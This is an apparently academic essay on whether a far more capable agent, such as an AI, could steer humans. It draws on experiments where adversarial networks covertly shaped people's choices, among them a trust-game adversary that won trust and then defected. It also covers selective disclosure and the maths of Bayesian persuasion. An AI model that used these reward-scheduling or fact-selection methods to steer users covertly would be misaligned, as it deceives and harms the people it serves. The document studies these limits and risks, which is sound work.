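Bouneffouf and colleagues rely on something like the third step. They argue that AI would cross a dangerous threshold if it could care for, manipulate and use weaker agents as humans do with animals, and they propose simulations to test how an AI system would treat weaker agents. In one example, a household robot might help a stuck cleaning robot, restrict its movements or leave a malfunctioning toy to fail. They do not try to show that a powerful AI could direct humans as people direct dogs.

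The first step confuses the trainer's reasons with the animal's. The dog at the cupboard doesn't know why the trainer wants the door shut, but it is working for food, which it wants. (Whether a dog can act for a reason in the full sense is a further question.) The food is close to a wage or a bribe, which people understand very well. So training shows that an agent can get what it wants while hiding its purposes, but not that it can do so without offering something the other party cares about.

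Hidden purposes may be enough to worry about, even when whoever is being steered has a reason for each step. A trainer shapes a dog's behaviour one small step at a time and never needs the dog to agree to the final result. The dog has no view about that result, so the trainer overrides no objection. A person might well object to where the steps were leading, yet find each one worth taking when it came. Shaping is therefore a better model of how someone could steer people past their own objections than of how someone could steer them without any reasons.

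The second step is the weakest. The gap in intelligence between humans and dogs is about the same everywhere, but how much people direct dogs varies enormously. Lea and Osthaus estimate that the world has between 400 million and 1.2 billion dogs. Most are village dogs that people tolerate and partly feed. They scavenge for the rest of their food, and presumably few of them get much training. The obedient minority differ in that somebody controls their food and where they can go, spends months training them, and often chose their parents. Intelligence helps people use these powers well, but it doesn't give people the powers.

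Even with all these powers, training often fails when an animal badly wants something else. A dog that comes when called in the garden may not come when it is chasing a deer. Barak and Edelman's bone is another example. Their remark is a fair objection to the idea that a clever agent can get a weaker one to do anything, but it has little bearing on the many things the weaker one doesn't mind doing.

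One objection to the third step is that people can leave, compare notes with others and ask what a would-be trainer is up to, and hardly anyone has the control over them that an owner has over a dog. But the step is also plausible, because language gives access to people that no trainer has to a dog. A trainer must wait for the dog to act and then reward it at once, whereas a speaker can describe an action the listener has never performed and promise payment for it next year. A person may learn from one sentence what takes a dog hundreds of repetitions. Conversation can also do harm. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people making financial decisions moved to a harmful option in 61 per cent of cases after talking with a covertly manipulative AI system, compared with 28 per cent after talking with a neutral one.

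But language mostly works by being understood, so the more an agent relies on it, the more its steering resembles giving reasons, good or bad, rather than training an animal. Language makes it more likely that a far more capable agent could steer people, but less likely that it would need to bypass their understanding.

### Training people with rewards

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built a system that learned to steer human volunteers' choices without saying anything to them. The method was much closer to animal training than to conversation.

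In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, an adversarial neural network set whether each square would pay. Its aim was to make people prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it could not do this by giving the target more rewards.

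The researchers first trained a model on the choices of 484 people who had done the task under other conditions, until it could predict what a person would do next. They then trained the adversary using this model as a simulated person, giving the adversary a point each time the simulated person chose the target. They tested the adversary on 157 new people, using the model to keep track of each person's history during the session.

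These people chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 for an even split. In simulations, the adversary tended to start by rewarding the target. Once the player was choosing it regularly, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square, where the player was unlikely to find them. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. With players who often alternated, it predicted when they would switch back to the target and assigned the other square's rewards to those turns.

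The adversary's practice on a simulated person bears on the objection to the analogy that training takes many trials. The adversary did need a very large number, but nearly all of them were with the model, and each human sat through only one session. The model also had to match the target. An adversary that had practised on a standard learning algorithm managed only 58 per cent against a simulated human, and one that had practised on simulated humans managed 55 per cent against the algorithm.

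A second task tested self-control by asking people to press a key whenever a common symbol appeared and hold back when a rare one did, over 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols and had no access to people's responses during the task. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary spread the rare symbols through the session but put more of them near the end, when people were more likely to make errors.

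The third was a game of trust with ten rounds. In each round a human investor received 20 units and could pass any number to the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor passed on, and the adversary then decided how much to return. One version of the adversary tried to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first to win the investor's trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Another version aimed for equal earnings and narrowed the gap between the two players, which shows that the same method can serve a benign purpose as well as a selfish one.

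These results are impressive, but the conditions were very favourable to the adversary. It controlled every reward in the first task, people had no other source of information, and only a few cents were at stake. Nobody had a reason to care about one square more than the other, so the experiment is closer to teaching a dog to touch a door than to taking away its bone. The adversary also probably did not bypass anyone's reasoning in the first task. People saw the target pay and sensibly chose it more often, but the adversary had arranged for them to see a misleading sample. The second task comes nearer to a bypass, since the players knew what they were supposed to do and failed to do it, but there the adversary gained only about two extra errors in 350 trials.

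Later work suggests that the neural networks were not essential. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues entered an international competition based on the same two-option task, with 100 choices and the same 25 rewards on each side. They designed their program by hand, on the hunch that people like regular patterns. It first rewarded every second choice of the favoured option, then every third, and so on up to every fifth, then more often again. If the player tried the other option, the pattern paused until the player came back.

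The program beat every other entry. People picked the favoured option 69.8 per cent of the time and won no more than they would have by choosing at random. The result is almost identical to the 2020 adversary's, though nobody ran the two side by side. This gives some support to the sceptics' view that returns to intelligence diminish. On this task, at least, a good guess about human nature seems to have worked as well as extensive machine learning. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues warn that the effect may be weaker outside the laboratory, but they also think a better-designed program could outperform theirs.

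People also differ in how much such a program can influence them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied adversarial rewards in two tasks like those of Dezfouli and colleagues and found that 36 per cent of people resisted. A small network fitted to someone's earlier behaviour could predict fairly well how susceptible that person would be. They propose using such networks to check whether an online service is covertly steering its users, though the same predictions would also help a manipulator choose targets.

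We can't tell from these studies whether understanding what is going on would protect people, because the players did not know that anyone was trying to steer them. Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026) come closer to an answer in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*. They asked 504 people to choose between coloured options that appeared at random on the left or right of a screen. Only the colour affected the chance of a reward. The researchers told participants to ignore the position, and participants had to answer every question in a quiz on the rules correctly before they could start.

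Position still influenced their choices. When the next trial offered two different colours, so that the last result was no guide to what to choose, people were about four percentage points more likely to pick the same side again if it had just brought a reward. The effect persisted in a separate group of 158 people who practised on three consecutive days. It also appeared when the researchers made position relevant and colour irrelevant. People with lower working memory capacity, who could hold less in mind at once, showed it more strongly.

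These people understood the rules and had money to gain by following them, yet an irrelevant reward still swayed them. That is better evidence that understanding can be bypassed than anything the adversaries achieved. But nobody was trying to exploit the effect, and it shifted choices by only a few points between options that people had little reason to care about.

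## The case that a reason must be one its recipient can respond to

Ben-Artzi and colleagues found that participants tended to choose the same side of the screen again after it had brought a reward, although they knew that the side made no difference. The reward changed what they did without giving them a reason to do it. Many philosophers think that a fact is a reason for someone only if that person can respond to it. If so, a far more capable agent might be able to influence a weaker one in many ways, but it could give the weaker agent only reasons that agent could respond to.

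### The response constraint

Way and Whiting, in *Reasons and Guidance*, call this idea the response constraint. They state it roughly as follows: a fact *p* is a reason for you to do something only if you are able to do it for the reason that *p*. The constraint concerns normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action or a belief, whether or not anyone has noticed them. It rests on the thought that the purpose of reasons is to guide people. A reason is a kind of recommendation, and a recommendation has little point if its recipient could never act on it.

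The constraint would explain why some things have reasons and others don't. When the soil is dry, it would be equally good if Lilian turned on the sprinkler or if it rained, but only Lilian has a reason to water the garden. This is plausibly because she, unlike the clouds, can act on the fact that the soil is dry.

The response constraint is stricter than the principle that people have reasons to do only what they can do. Suppose Jane is seriously ill and is more likely to survive if she believes that she will. She may well be able to believe it, for instance if her doctor shows her encouraging test results. But she can't believe it for the reason that believing it would help her, because that is no evidence that it is true. So under the constraint, the benefit is not a reason for her to believe it, though it might be a reason to visit a hypnotist.

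Bribes and threats can't directly change beliefs either. If a capable agent pays people to say that the earth is flat, the money is a good reason for them to say it, but it can't directly make them believe it. To change beliefs by giving reasons, an agent has to offer evidence, so the weaker party's ability to follow evidence matters more than it does when the aim is only to change behaviour.

### The surprise party

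The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Mark Schroeder's example of Nate, who loves successful surprise parties and can't stand unsuccessful ones. A surprise party is waiting for Nate in his living room, which seems to give him a reason to go in. But he can't go in for that reason, because he would have to know about the party, and then it would no longer be a surprise. Philosophers call such reasons elusive. Being more intelligent wouldn't help Nate act on this reason, because the fact would still stop being true when he learned it.

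Some defenders of the constraint reply that the party is not a reason for Nate to do anything, though it may be a reason for him to be glad if he happens to go in, or for his friends to send him there. This reply is hard to accept because, as Way and Whiting point out about a similar case, a friend who knew about the party could sensibly say there was a reason to go, even though she couldn't say what it was.

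Way and Whiting themselves reply by distinguishing two senses of "able". When the tennis player Andy Murray is on a plane with his racket in the hold, he is able to serve in the sense that he has the skill, but in another sense he isn't able to serve until he gets the racket back. They call the skill a general ability and the power to use it here and now a specific ability, and they argue that reasons require only the general kind. Nate can't make the party his reason for going into the living room, but he can generally do things because they will bring him something he enjoys, such as going into a room because a surprise present is waiting there. The need for secrecy only stops him from using that ability this time.

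They have a separate argument for requiring no more than this. Joel loves a flavour of ice cream that he can get only in Madison, Wisconsin, but his wife, career and friends all keep him in Los Angeles. The ice cream is a tiny reason for him to move, and he could never bring himself to move for it. If reasons required specific ability, one this badly outweighed would not be a reason at all.

Sinclair (2016), in *On the Connection between Normative Reasons and the Possibility of Acting*, argues that Nate can act on the elusive reason with someone's help. Suppose LeTrain, whose judgement Nate rightly trusts, tells him only that he has a reason to go into the living room. Nate believes her and goes in. LeTrain would have said nothing if there had been no party, and a chain of sensible reasoning connects the party to Nate's action, though LeTrain does part of that reasoning. Sinclair concludes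 that Nate acts for the reason that there is a party, even though he doesn't know about it.

If LeTrain were wrong and Nate found only a half-eaten pizza, he would naturally say that there had been no reason to come in. That would be false if his real reason were LeTrain's advice, as someone might object.

If Sinclair is right, the response constraint limits a capable agent much less than it first seemed. People could act on reasons far beyond their understanding if they trusted someone who understood those reasons. Sinclair also considers a still looser view. Tate enjoys aimless walks and loves coming across spiders' webs on them. Loco knows that there are webs in a nearby glade and that Tate unconsciously prefers well-lit paths, so he lights the path to the glade. She wanders in and is delighted. Sinclair thinks it is not obvious that Tate fails to act for the reason that there are webs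 in the glade, because Loco reasoned from the webs to her walk, though Tate did not.

That seems to stretch the idea too far. If a farmer opens a gate because the grass is better in the next field, then on this view the cattle walk through it for that reason, even though they haven't seen the grass yet. Almost any successful steering of someone for their own benefit would count as giving them a reason. Nate can at least consider whether to believe LeTrain, and could decide not to, while Tate has nothing to consider.

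Caldas (2024), in *Normative reasons and motivational capacities*, gives up the constraint instead. Even a very weak version, which requires only that in some possible situation believing the fact would move the person to act, fails in Nate's case, because he cannot believe there is a party while it is still a surprise.

Caldas also rejects the principle that people who ought to do something must be able to work this out beforehand from the facts that make it so. Suppose Nate goes to a dull family lunch on his birthday, which everyone there has forgotten, while his friends wait for him at home. When he hears about the party the next day, he will think he should have gone home, and the party will be the reason why. Caldas adds the example of someone choosing between philosophy and art as a life. They can't yet know which will succeed, although success may be much of what makes the choice right.

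The birthday example is convincing. The career example is less so, because it is unclear how a success that hasn't happened yet could already count in favour of anything. Caldas also sets aside versions of the constraint that don't require the person to believe the fact, including Way and Whiting's and Sinclair's, so the argument does not refute them.

### Iron in the spinach

Surprise parties are a special case. A difference in knowledge creates a more common problem. Way and Whiting give the example of Elliot, who has no concept of iron. The fact that spinach contains iron seems to be a reason for him to eat it, but he can't eat it for that reason because he can't think that it contains iron. They conclude that the relevant ability must be broader. Elliot can eat things because they are good for him, and the iron in spinach is a reason for him to eat it because iron is good for him. In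 general, they suggest, the ability must match an explanation of why the fact is a reason.

The match matters because a good reason can move someone in the wrong way. Imagine a person so afraid of spiders that any remark about them convinces him one is near. He hears that there is a web in the window and that a web there means a spider is nearby, so he concludes that one is. The premises support the conclusion, but he would have drawn it from any other premises about spiders. An adviser who knew about the phobia could give him true and relevant premises and still be relying on his fear.

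Way and Whiting's treatment of Elliot is sensible, but it weakens the response constraint considerably. A fact that people can't understand may still be a reason for them if it belongs to a kind they can respond to, and nearly every adult can respond to facts about health, money or safety. An engineer's calculation that a bridge will collapse in a high wind is a reason for every pedestrian to stay off it. So the constraint, in its most defensible form, excludes only reasons of a kind that the weaker agent can't respond to at all, and doesn't require the weaker agent to be able to grasp the stronger agent's reasons. Anyone who wants a tighter limit has to distinguish between there being a reason for someone and that person's having it.

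### Ten minutes or ten years

For the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, whether someone has a reason depends partly on how much thought it would take to reach or overturn it. According to Taylor's *Public Justification and the Reactive Attitudes*, Gaus holds that people have a sufficient reason to believe or do something if and only if they reached that reason by reasoning well and a "respectable amount" of reasoning would not turn up a defeater, meaning something that undoes the reason. Gaus's example was Aristotle, who had no reason to accept particle physics, even though it is true, because he couldn't have understood the facts that support it. He could have accepted it only by being irrational.

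Suppose Maria is looking for a house and has an adviser who reasons far better than she does. The adviser warns her against a house by the river because it has flooded in three of the past ten winters and no insurer will cover it. Maria can check the records and think the matter over in ten minutes. If she does, and no reasonable amount of further thought would show her anything wrong with the argument, she has a sufficient reason not to buy the house.

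The adviser also warns her against a house on a hill. It has never flooded, but the adviser has worked out from the structure of the rock that the hillside will collapse within five years. The argument is sound, but Maria would need ten years of study to follow it. She has not reached its conclusion by good reasoning, and no respectable amount of reasoning would get her there. She does have a ten-minute argument for buying: the house is cheap, dry and close to her work, and it passed its survey. The state of the rock defeats that argument, but she wouldn't discover this with as much thought as one could expect of a house buyer. By Gaus's definition, then, Maria has a sufficient reason to buy the house and her adviser has a decisive reason to warn her against it, though neither has reasoned badly.

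The consideration that settles the matter for the adviser is therefore not a reason Maria has. She may have good reason to trust the adviser, but that would be a different reason, based on the adviser's record and not on the rock.

The adviser can't meet this requirement by saying that Maria would agree if she were cleverer. Gaus did allow some idealisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains that he asked what people would be justified in believing after a respectable amount of good reasoning from their own commitments. But he required that the real people be able to follow their idealised counterparts' reasoning, which rules out a Maria with ten years of geology behind her.

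Gaus gave no figure for a respectable amount of reasoning, because the amount depends on who is reasoning. In *On Theorizing about Public Reason*, Gaus (2013) compared a bus driver with a government minister in Germany in 1939, and held that the minister had to think far more carefully to have thought enough. If Maria were choosing a site for a school for the town, we might expect her to hire a geologist. So which reasons people have depends on their responsibilities as well as their abilities, and two equally able people may have different reasons.

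Gaus needed the definition for a theory of moral demands. He held that resenting people for breaking a rule makes sense only if they could have reasoned their way to seeing that they should follow it. Taylor objects that conscientious SS officers deserved resentment even if good reasoning from their own values would never have led them to accept a rule against what they did. Gaus, answering a similar objection about Goebbels, doubted that Nazi leaders had reasoned well, since their ideology was openly hostile to reason. But this dispute is about blame, and Taylor could be right about the officers without showing that Maria has a reason to avoid the hill.

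A more serious worry is that people can have a sufficient reason, in Gaus's sense, to do something that there is no reason to do. Taylor uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which Alice orders a gin and tonic and the bartender hands her a glass of petrol. There is no reason for her to drink it, but she may have a sufficient reason to, because she justifiably believes it is gin. (Gaus later wrote that he took no stand on what a reason is, and that his concern was with what people can reason themselves into believing or endorsing.) An adviser who wanted Maria to buy the house on the hill could give her the ten-minute argument for it, knowing she would not find the flaw in the argument in time. A requirement to give sufficient reasons in this sense would therefore not stop a stronger agent from misleading a weaker one.

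### Changing someone's goals by argument

The adviser has so far assumed that Maria wants a house that will stay where it is. An agent might also want to change what she wants, but Williams thought argument could do this only within limits. In his view, people have a reason to do something only if they could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from motivations they already have. He called such reasons internal, and doubted that there were any others.

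On the usual reading, which Way and Whiting describe, the response constraint is one of his premises:

1. A fact is a reason for people to do something only if they can do it for that reason.
2. People can do something for a reason only if they think that doing it will serve some desire or aim of theirs.
3. Therefore a fact is a reason for people to do something only if it connects doing it with some desire or aim of theirs.

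The second premise is a theory of motivation that philosophers usually trace to David Hume.

Williams thought deliberation could do more than find the best means to a fixed end. Sinclair quotes his examples: finding the most convenient or pleasant way to satisfy a desire, ordering several aims so that they fit together, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and working out what would make an evening entertaining. A skilful arguer can use all of these. Suppose Tom has spent ten years trying to become a partner in a law firm. A perceptive friend might get him to see that he wants the partnership in order to win his father's respect, that he already has that respect, and that he would rather spend the time with his children. Tom would then give up a goal that had shaped his life, and his friend would not have needed to give him a new motive.

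In an example Williams borrowed from Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family urges him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life, and all his desires lead him elsewhere. In Williams's view, Owen has no reason to join, so his family can't persuade him by sound reasoning, however clever they are.

To change someone's goals by argument alone, then, an agent must start from something the person already cares about and proceed by steps the person can follow. Greater intelligence would help with both. A very capable arguer might notice motives that the person had overlooked, and build arguments from them that nobody else would have thought of. Most people care about so many things, and so vaguely, that there may be plausible arguments from their concerns to opposite conclusions. But if Williams is right, even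 the best arguer can't give people a reason to adopt an aim that nothing they care about supports. Owen is protected by what he cares about, so he might be no easier to persuade if he were cleverer, whereas Maria would see the point about the rock at once if she knew more geology.

The limit may be less strict than Williams thought. If reasons require only a general ability to respond to them, as Way and Whiting hold, Owen may have a reason to join the army, provided that pride has led him to sign up for other things, such as tennis tournaments. They add that Humeans could still call the reason very weak, because it would be so hard for pride to move him to become a soldier. In that case, his family could appeal to a reason he has, but only a weak one.

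A deeper objection is that people sometimes acquire values that nothing in their earlier motives supported. The philosopher John McDowell raised the possibility of such conversions in a 1995 reply to Williams. A man who has never cared about the poor might spend a winter among them and come to care about them deeply. He did not reason his way there from his old motives, but he may say, with some justice, that he had always had reasons to help and had been blind to them. If he is right, Williams was wrong about which reasons there are. Williams's point about argument still holds, though, because no argument changed the man. An agent that deliberately brought about such a conversion would have changed someone's goals by something other than argument, even if it changed them for the better.

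In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes something between deliberation and conversion. A student takes a music class because she hopes to come to love classical music. She can't act on its full value, since she doesn't yet appreciate it, but she isn't there just for an easy grade either. She might promise herself chocolate for staying awake to the end of a symphony, while hoping that one day she won't need it. Callard calls such a person's reasons proleptic, meaning that she acts in anticipation of a value she grasps only dimly and is trying to grasp better.

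Williams could reply that the student already wants to become a music lover and that the class serves this desire. That seems true, but the desire gives her only a vague idea of what she will come to value, or why. Her case makes it hard to sort reasons neatly into those people can respond to and those they can't, because she can respond to the value of music a little and gets better at it by trying. It also suggests that a good teacher can change a student's goals in ways that no argument could have on the first day. The student has to trust the teacher about where the lessons lead, and a bad teacher could take advantage of that. Still, she can drop the class, and she is trying to change, unlike the dog that also got a treat at each stage as it learned to shut a cupboard door.

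### Animals and higher-order reasons

Whether that dog shut the door for a reason depends on what responding to a reason involves. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, imagine a gazelle that looks around a waterhole, sees no predators and believes it is safe to drink. When it hears a rustle in the bushes, it changes its mind and runs. The gazelle has responded to evidence without thinking about it as evidence. Melis and Monsó call this unreflective responsiveness and think many animals are clearly capable of it. Reflective responsiveness requires an animal to recognise something as evidence and assess it. Philosophers who believe only humans are rational usually have this in mind, and many of them think it requires language.

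Melis and Monsó propose a different test, using evidence that shows only that the grounds for a belief were poor. The rustle, by contrast, was evidence that the gazelle's belief was false. If Amy says that it is raining and you then learn that she is often wrong about the weather, you have less reason to believe her, but you haven't learned that it is dry. Amy's record is a higher-order reason, meaning one that changes how much another reason counts. To respond to such a reason, an animal would have to treat what it had been relying on as evidence and judge it.

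They find signs of this in an experiment on dogs by Takaoka and other researchers. A person first pointed to a container with food in it, then pointed misleadingly, and finally pointed correctly again. In the last stage, the dogs tended not to follow this person's pointing, but they did follow a new person's. So the dogs had not simply grown tired of the game, and they may have judged the first person unreliable.

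Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, are sympathetic to the conclusion but argue that such experiments can't support it. The dogs learned about the first person by repeatedly finding no food where that person pointed. This could have weakened their association between that person's pointing and food, or made them dislike the person, without their thinking about the quality of the evidence. They had no such history with the newcomer. Niederl and Virányi call this the acquisition problem. It arises whenever animals learn that a source is unreliable by being disappointed in the same kind of task used to test them.

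Niederl and Virányi raise the same problem for an experiment in which chimpanzees chose between two grapes behind lenses that made the big one look small and the small one look big. The chimpanzees learned to pick the one that looked smaller. Melis and Monsó think the chimpanzees understood that the lenses were misleading them, but Niederl and Virányi suggest that they had merely learned to avoid the bigger-looking grape when it was in its box. But Melis and Monsó note that chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn to choose a smaller item to get a larger one. This makes the lens experiment somewhat better evidence than the one with dogs.

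Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, gave chimpanzees conflicting evidence about where a reward was. A weak clue might be the sound of a treat in a shaken box, and a strong clue the sight of the treat, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*. The chimpanzees kept their first belief when the evidence against it was weaker and changed their minds when it was stronger. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees explicitly represented and weighed the evidence. Niederl and Virányi reply that the chimpanzees had no need to judge how good the old evidence had been, because the new evidence overrode it rather than just casting doubt on it. Even so, the chimpanzees must have been sensitive to how strong the clues were, which the gazelle did not need to be.

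Niederl and Virányi propose a better test. An animal can reach food through either a transparent tunnel or an opaque one. Normally the choice makes no difference, but the opaque tunnel is better if a competitor is watching. The animal would learn about the food, the tunnels and the competitor in separate sessions, and the researchers would then record its first choice with all three present. If it chose the opaque tunnel, it could not be relying on an association it had already learned between the three.

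The outcome would affect how we describe animal training, but not what trained dogs do. If unreflective responsiveness is enough, trainers give dogs reasons all the time, and even a sheepdog is not an example of steering without reasons. If responding to reasons requires reflection, and dogs are incapable of it, trainers steer them without giving them reasons.

### Influence without reasons

Way and Whiting, Gaus and Williams disagree about what it takes for someone to have a reason, but none of them holds that giving people reasons is the only way to influence them. In Williams's example, Owen's family may have no argument that could persuade him to join the army. They could still threaten to disinherit him, which would give him a reason to enlist, though not the one they wanted him to have. Or they could have raised him from infancy, before he could weigh reasons, to love uniforms and despise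 civilians. It is true that family pride is no reason for Owen to join, but his family doesn't need to dispute this if they only want him in the army.

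## The case that true and understandable reasons can still be used to steer

A speaker with many good arguments can present only the ones that lead where she wants, and the listener may follow every step without noticing that she has left others out. If this works, a far more capable agent could get much of what it wants from a weaker one while giving only reasons the weaker one can grasp.

### Good reasons as levers

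*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) argues that manipulators need not bypass or subvert people's rational capacities, contrary to the common view. Janice's father did distort her reasoning with guilt, but Gorin thinks a manipulator can succeed without such distortion. The philosopher Claudia Mills had observed that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", caring whether they work rather than whether they are good, and concluded that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin replies that people who care only about what works will use good reasons whenever those work better.

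In one of Gorin's cases, Candidate Green runs for president solely to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she can't win on that issue, so she asks pollsters which policies voters like, adopts them and argues for them well. Once elected, she pursues emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies may have been the right ones. If so, her voters had good reasons to support her platform, understood those reasons and acted on them, yet she seems to have manipulated them.

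That seems right, but the voters did not know how much emissions mattered to her, which was relevant. Another of Gorin's cases is harder to explain this way. A woman plans to tell a colleague an enormous lie in two months and doubts he will believe it, so until then she gives him sensible advice and sound arguments, makes true claims that he can easily check, and criticises other people's lies. Then she has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. Everything she told him was true and useful, but if he later read her diary, he could fairly say she had been manipulating him all along.

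A sincere friend could have given him exactly the same advice, so one could object that only her plan was manipulative. But this is worrying because a listener who judges speakers by the quality of their reasons can't tell her from the sincere friend until she lies. Dezfouli and colleagues' system did much the same with money in the trust game.

### Leaving out what might mislead

*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes a milder practice, in which the speaker believes what she argues. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that he would probably count against her position. She thinks this would be a mistake, and she leaves the facts out to keep him from making it.

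Breakey calls this rational manipulation and sets five conditions for it. The persuader wants to convince someone of a claim, and she believes the claim is true and justified. She knows of accurate information that the listener might consider important evidence against it. She deliberately withholds this information in case it misleads him, and he has no compelling reason to expect her to withhold it. Breakey thinks Anna wrongs Bob even if she is right about abortion. Bob presumably wants to decide on all the evidence he would consider relevant, and Anna's case is more persuasive because it looks complete. Her method also fails what Breakey calls a sunlight test, because it depends on Bob not knowing what she is doing.

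A wide capability gap makes it more tempting to steer someone by choosing which true facts to mention. Maria's adviser, unable to explain the rock to her, could instead put her off the house on the hill by dwelling on its steep drive and draughty kitchen and not mentioning that it had passed its survey. The more an adviser knows, the more often the adviser will be right to think that an accurate fact would mislead the listener, and the harder it will be for the listener to notice that the fact was left out.

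### The prosecutor and the judge

Gorin and Breakey don't say how much a speaker can achieve by choosing what to reveal. Economists have worked this out exactly for a listener who reasons perfectly.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. (At exactly 50 per cent she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she convicts.) The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and what to ask witnesses, and must then report the full results truthfully. The judge knows what he chose and why. She revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the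 standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Take 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits them all. If he orders a perfect test, she convicts 30. He can do better with a worse test. Let it report "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for a fraction *x* of the 70 innocent ones, as a crude blood test might match everyone who left a stain and many people who did not. When the judge sees a report of "guilty", the probability that the defendant is guilty is

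30 / (30 + 70*x*).

This is at least 0.5 as long as 70*x* is no more than 30, so *x* can be as high as 3/7. At that value, the test reports "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge convicts these 60, although she knows that only 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor picked the test to get as many convictions as possible.

He can do this because she would have acquitted everyone anyway. Reports of innocence lose him no convictions, so he makes them completely convincing, and he makes reports of guilt only just convincing enough for her to convict. The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She decides 70 cases correctly, by convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would have decided the same number correctly by acquitting everyone without an investigation.

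There is a strict limit to this. If the judge expected the evidence to make her more confident of guilt on average, she should be more confident already. So her beliefs after the investigation must average out to her belief before it. Let *q* be the proportion of defendants she convicts and *t* the probability of guilt she requires. Her belief is at least *t* for those she convicts and at least zero for the rest, so the average is at least *qt*. Since the average must equal the prior,

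*q* ≤ prior / *t*.

With a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the maximum is 0.6, which the crude test reaches. A judge who required a probability of 0.9 would convict at most 33 of the 100 defendants, about three of them innocent. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that a request is a bad idea, and would agree only if it seemed at least as likely to be good as bad, will agree at most 2 per cent of the time.

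Greater intelligence can't raise this limit. Running more investigations can't either, because a series of them achieves nothing that a single well-chosen one could not, as long as the facts and the available actions stay the same. Kamenica (2019) makes this point in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, a survey of the field, and also reports that the best investigation is in general extremely hard to compute, though the courtroom case needs only school algebra. A more capable persuader would therefore get closer to the limit without passing it. This is perhaps the best support for the view that a listener's good judgement limits what a cleverer speaker can do.

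The model also assumes commitment, meaning that the prosecutor chooses his investigation openly and can't change or bury the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption for American courts by citing *Brady v. Maryland*, where the Supreme Court held in 1963 that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Prosecutors would volunteer the unfavourable evidence anyway. Most speakers are not bound like this, and somebody who asks an AI system for advice rarely sees what it considered and left out. But a rational listener trusts an uncommitted speaker less, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that such a speaker never gains more than a committed one, so the limit still holds.

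The assumptions about the judge are more doubtful. She knows every possibility, how often each test goes wrong and what the prosecutor wants, and she never miscalculates. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a post about applying the model to persuasive AI, the economist Tadepalli expects that in most real cases nobody could even list the possible states of the world.

### Listeners who miss something

The limit can fail when listeners make mistakes. Kamenica describes a model in which someone owns several news outlets and the audience doesn't allow for the connections between their reports. The same thing could happen in court if two experts told the judge the truth about a test, and she understood both reports but didn't realise they described the same test. She would count the evidence twice, so the test could implicate innocent people at a rate *x* as long as *x*² was at most 3/7, which allows a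 rate of up to about 65 per cent. At that rate she would convict 76 defendants out of 100. With ten such experts she would convict 94.

Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026), in *Causal Persuasion*, study listeners who have accurate data but don't know what causes what. The speaker in their model can't falsify the data, but she decides which variables to reveal and offers a causal story to explain them. A naive listener accepts any story that fits, so the speaker needs only a correlation between two things to convince that listener that one causes the other.

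A more sophisticated listener, who accepts a causal claim only if the data rule out every rival explanation, can still go wrong if the speaker reveals a well-chosen variable. People with an MBA earn more than people without one. Suppose that the degree itself does not raise pay, and that able and sociable people are more likely both to take an MBA and to earn well. An employee wonders whether the degree raises pay or whether high earners tend to take it. The business school then draws attention to job experience, which does raise pay. In the data, experience is unrelated to having an MBA overall, but the two are related among people who earn the same amount.

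If high pay led people to take MBAs, then experience, which raises pay, would be correlated with having an MBA across the whole population, and it isn't. The employee therefore concludes that experience and the degree each raise pay, the only remaining explanation that involves just these three variables. This conclusion is false, even though the employee reasoned carefully from true information.

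Someone trained in statistics would ask what else might affect both pay and education, so Burkovskaya and Starkov's sophisticated listener is less sophisticated than many real people. But a listener who asked might not find the answer, and a far more capable speaker would often know of causes that the listener had never heard of. The employee also lacks a protection that the judge had, because the judge's beliefs had to be right on average, whereas the school's campaign would mislead every employee who reasoned in this way.

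Still, Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that a speaker can never convince a sophisticated listener that a causal link runs opposite to its true direction. But correcting a false belief may be much harder than creating it. If an employer explains that ability affects both pay and education, the employee will find that MBAs still go with higher pay among equally able people, because social skills also affect both. The school needed to mention only one variable to create the belief, but to remove it the employer has to reveal every common cause, and there may be a great many.

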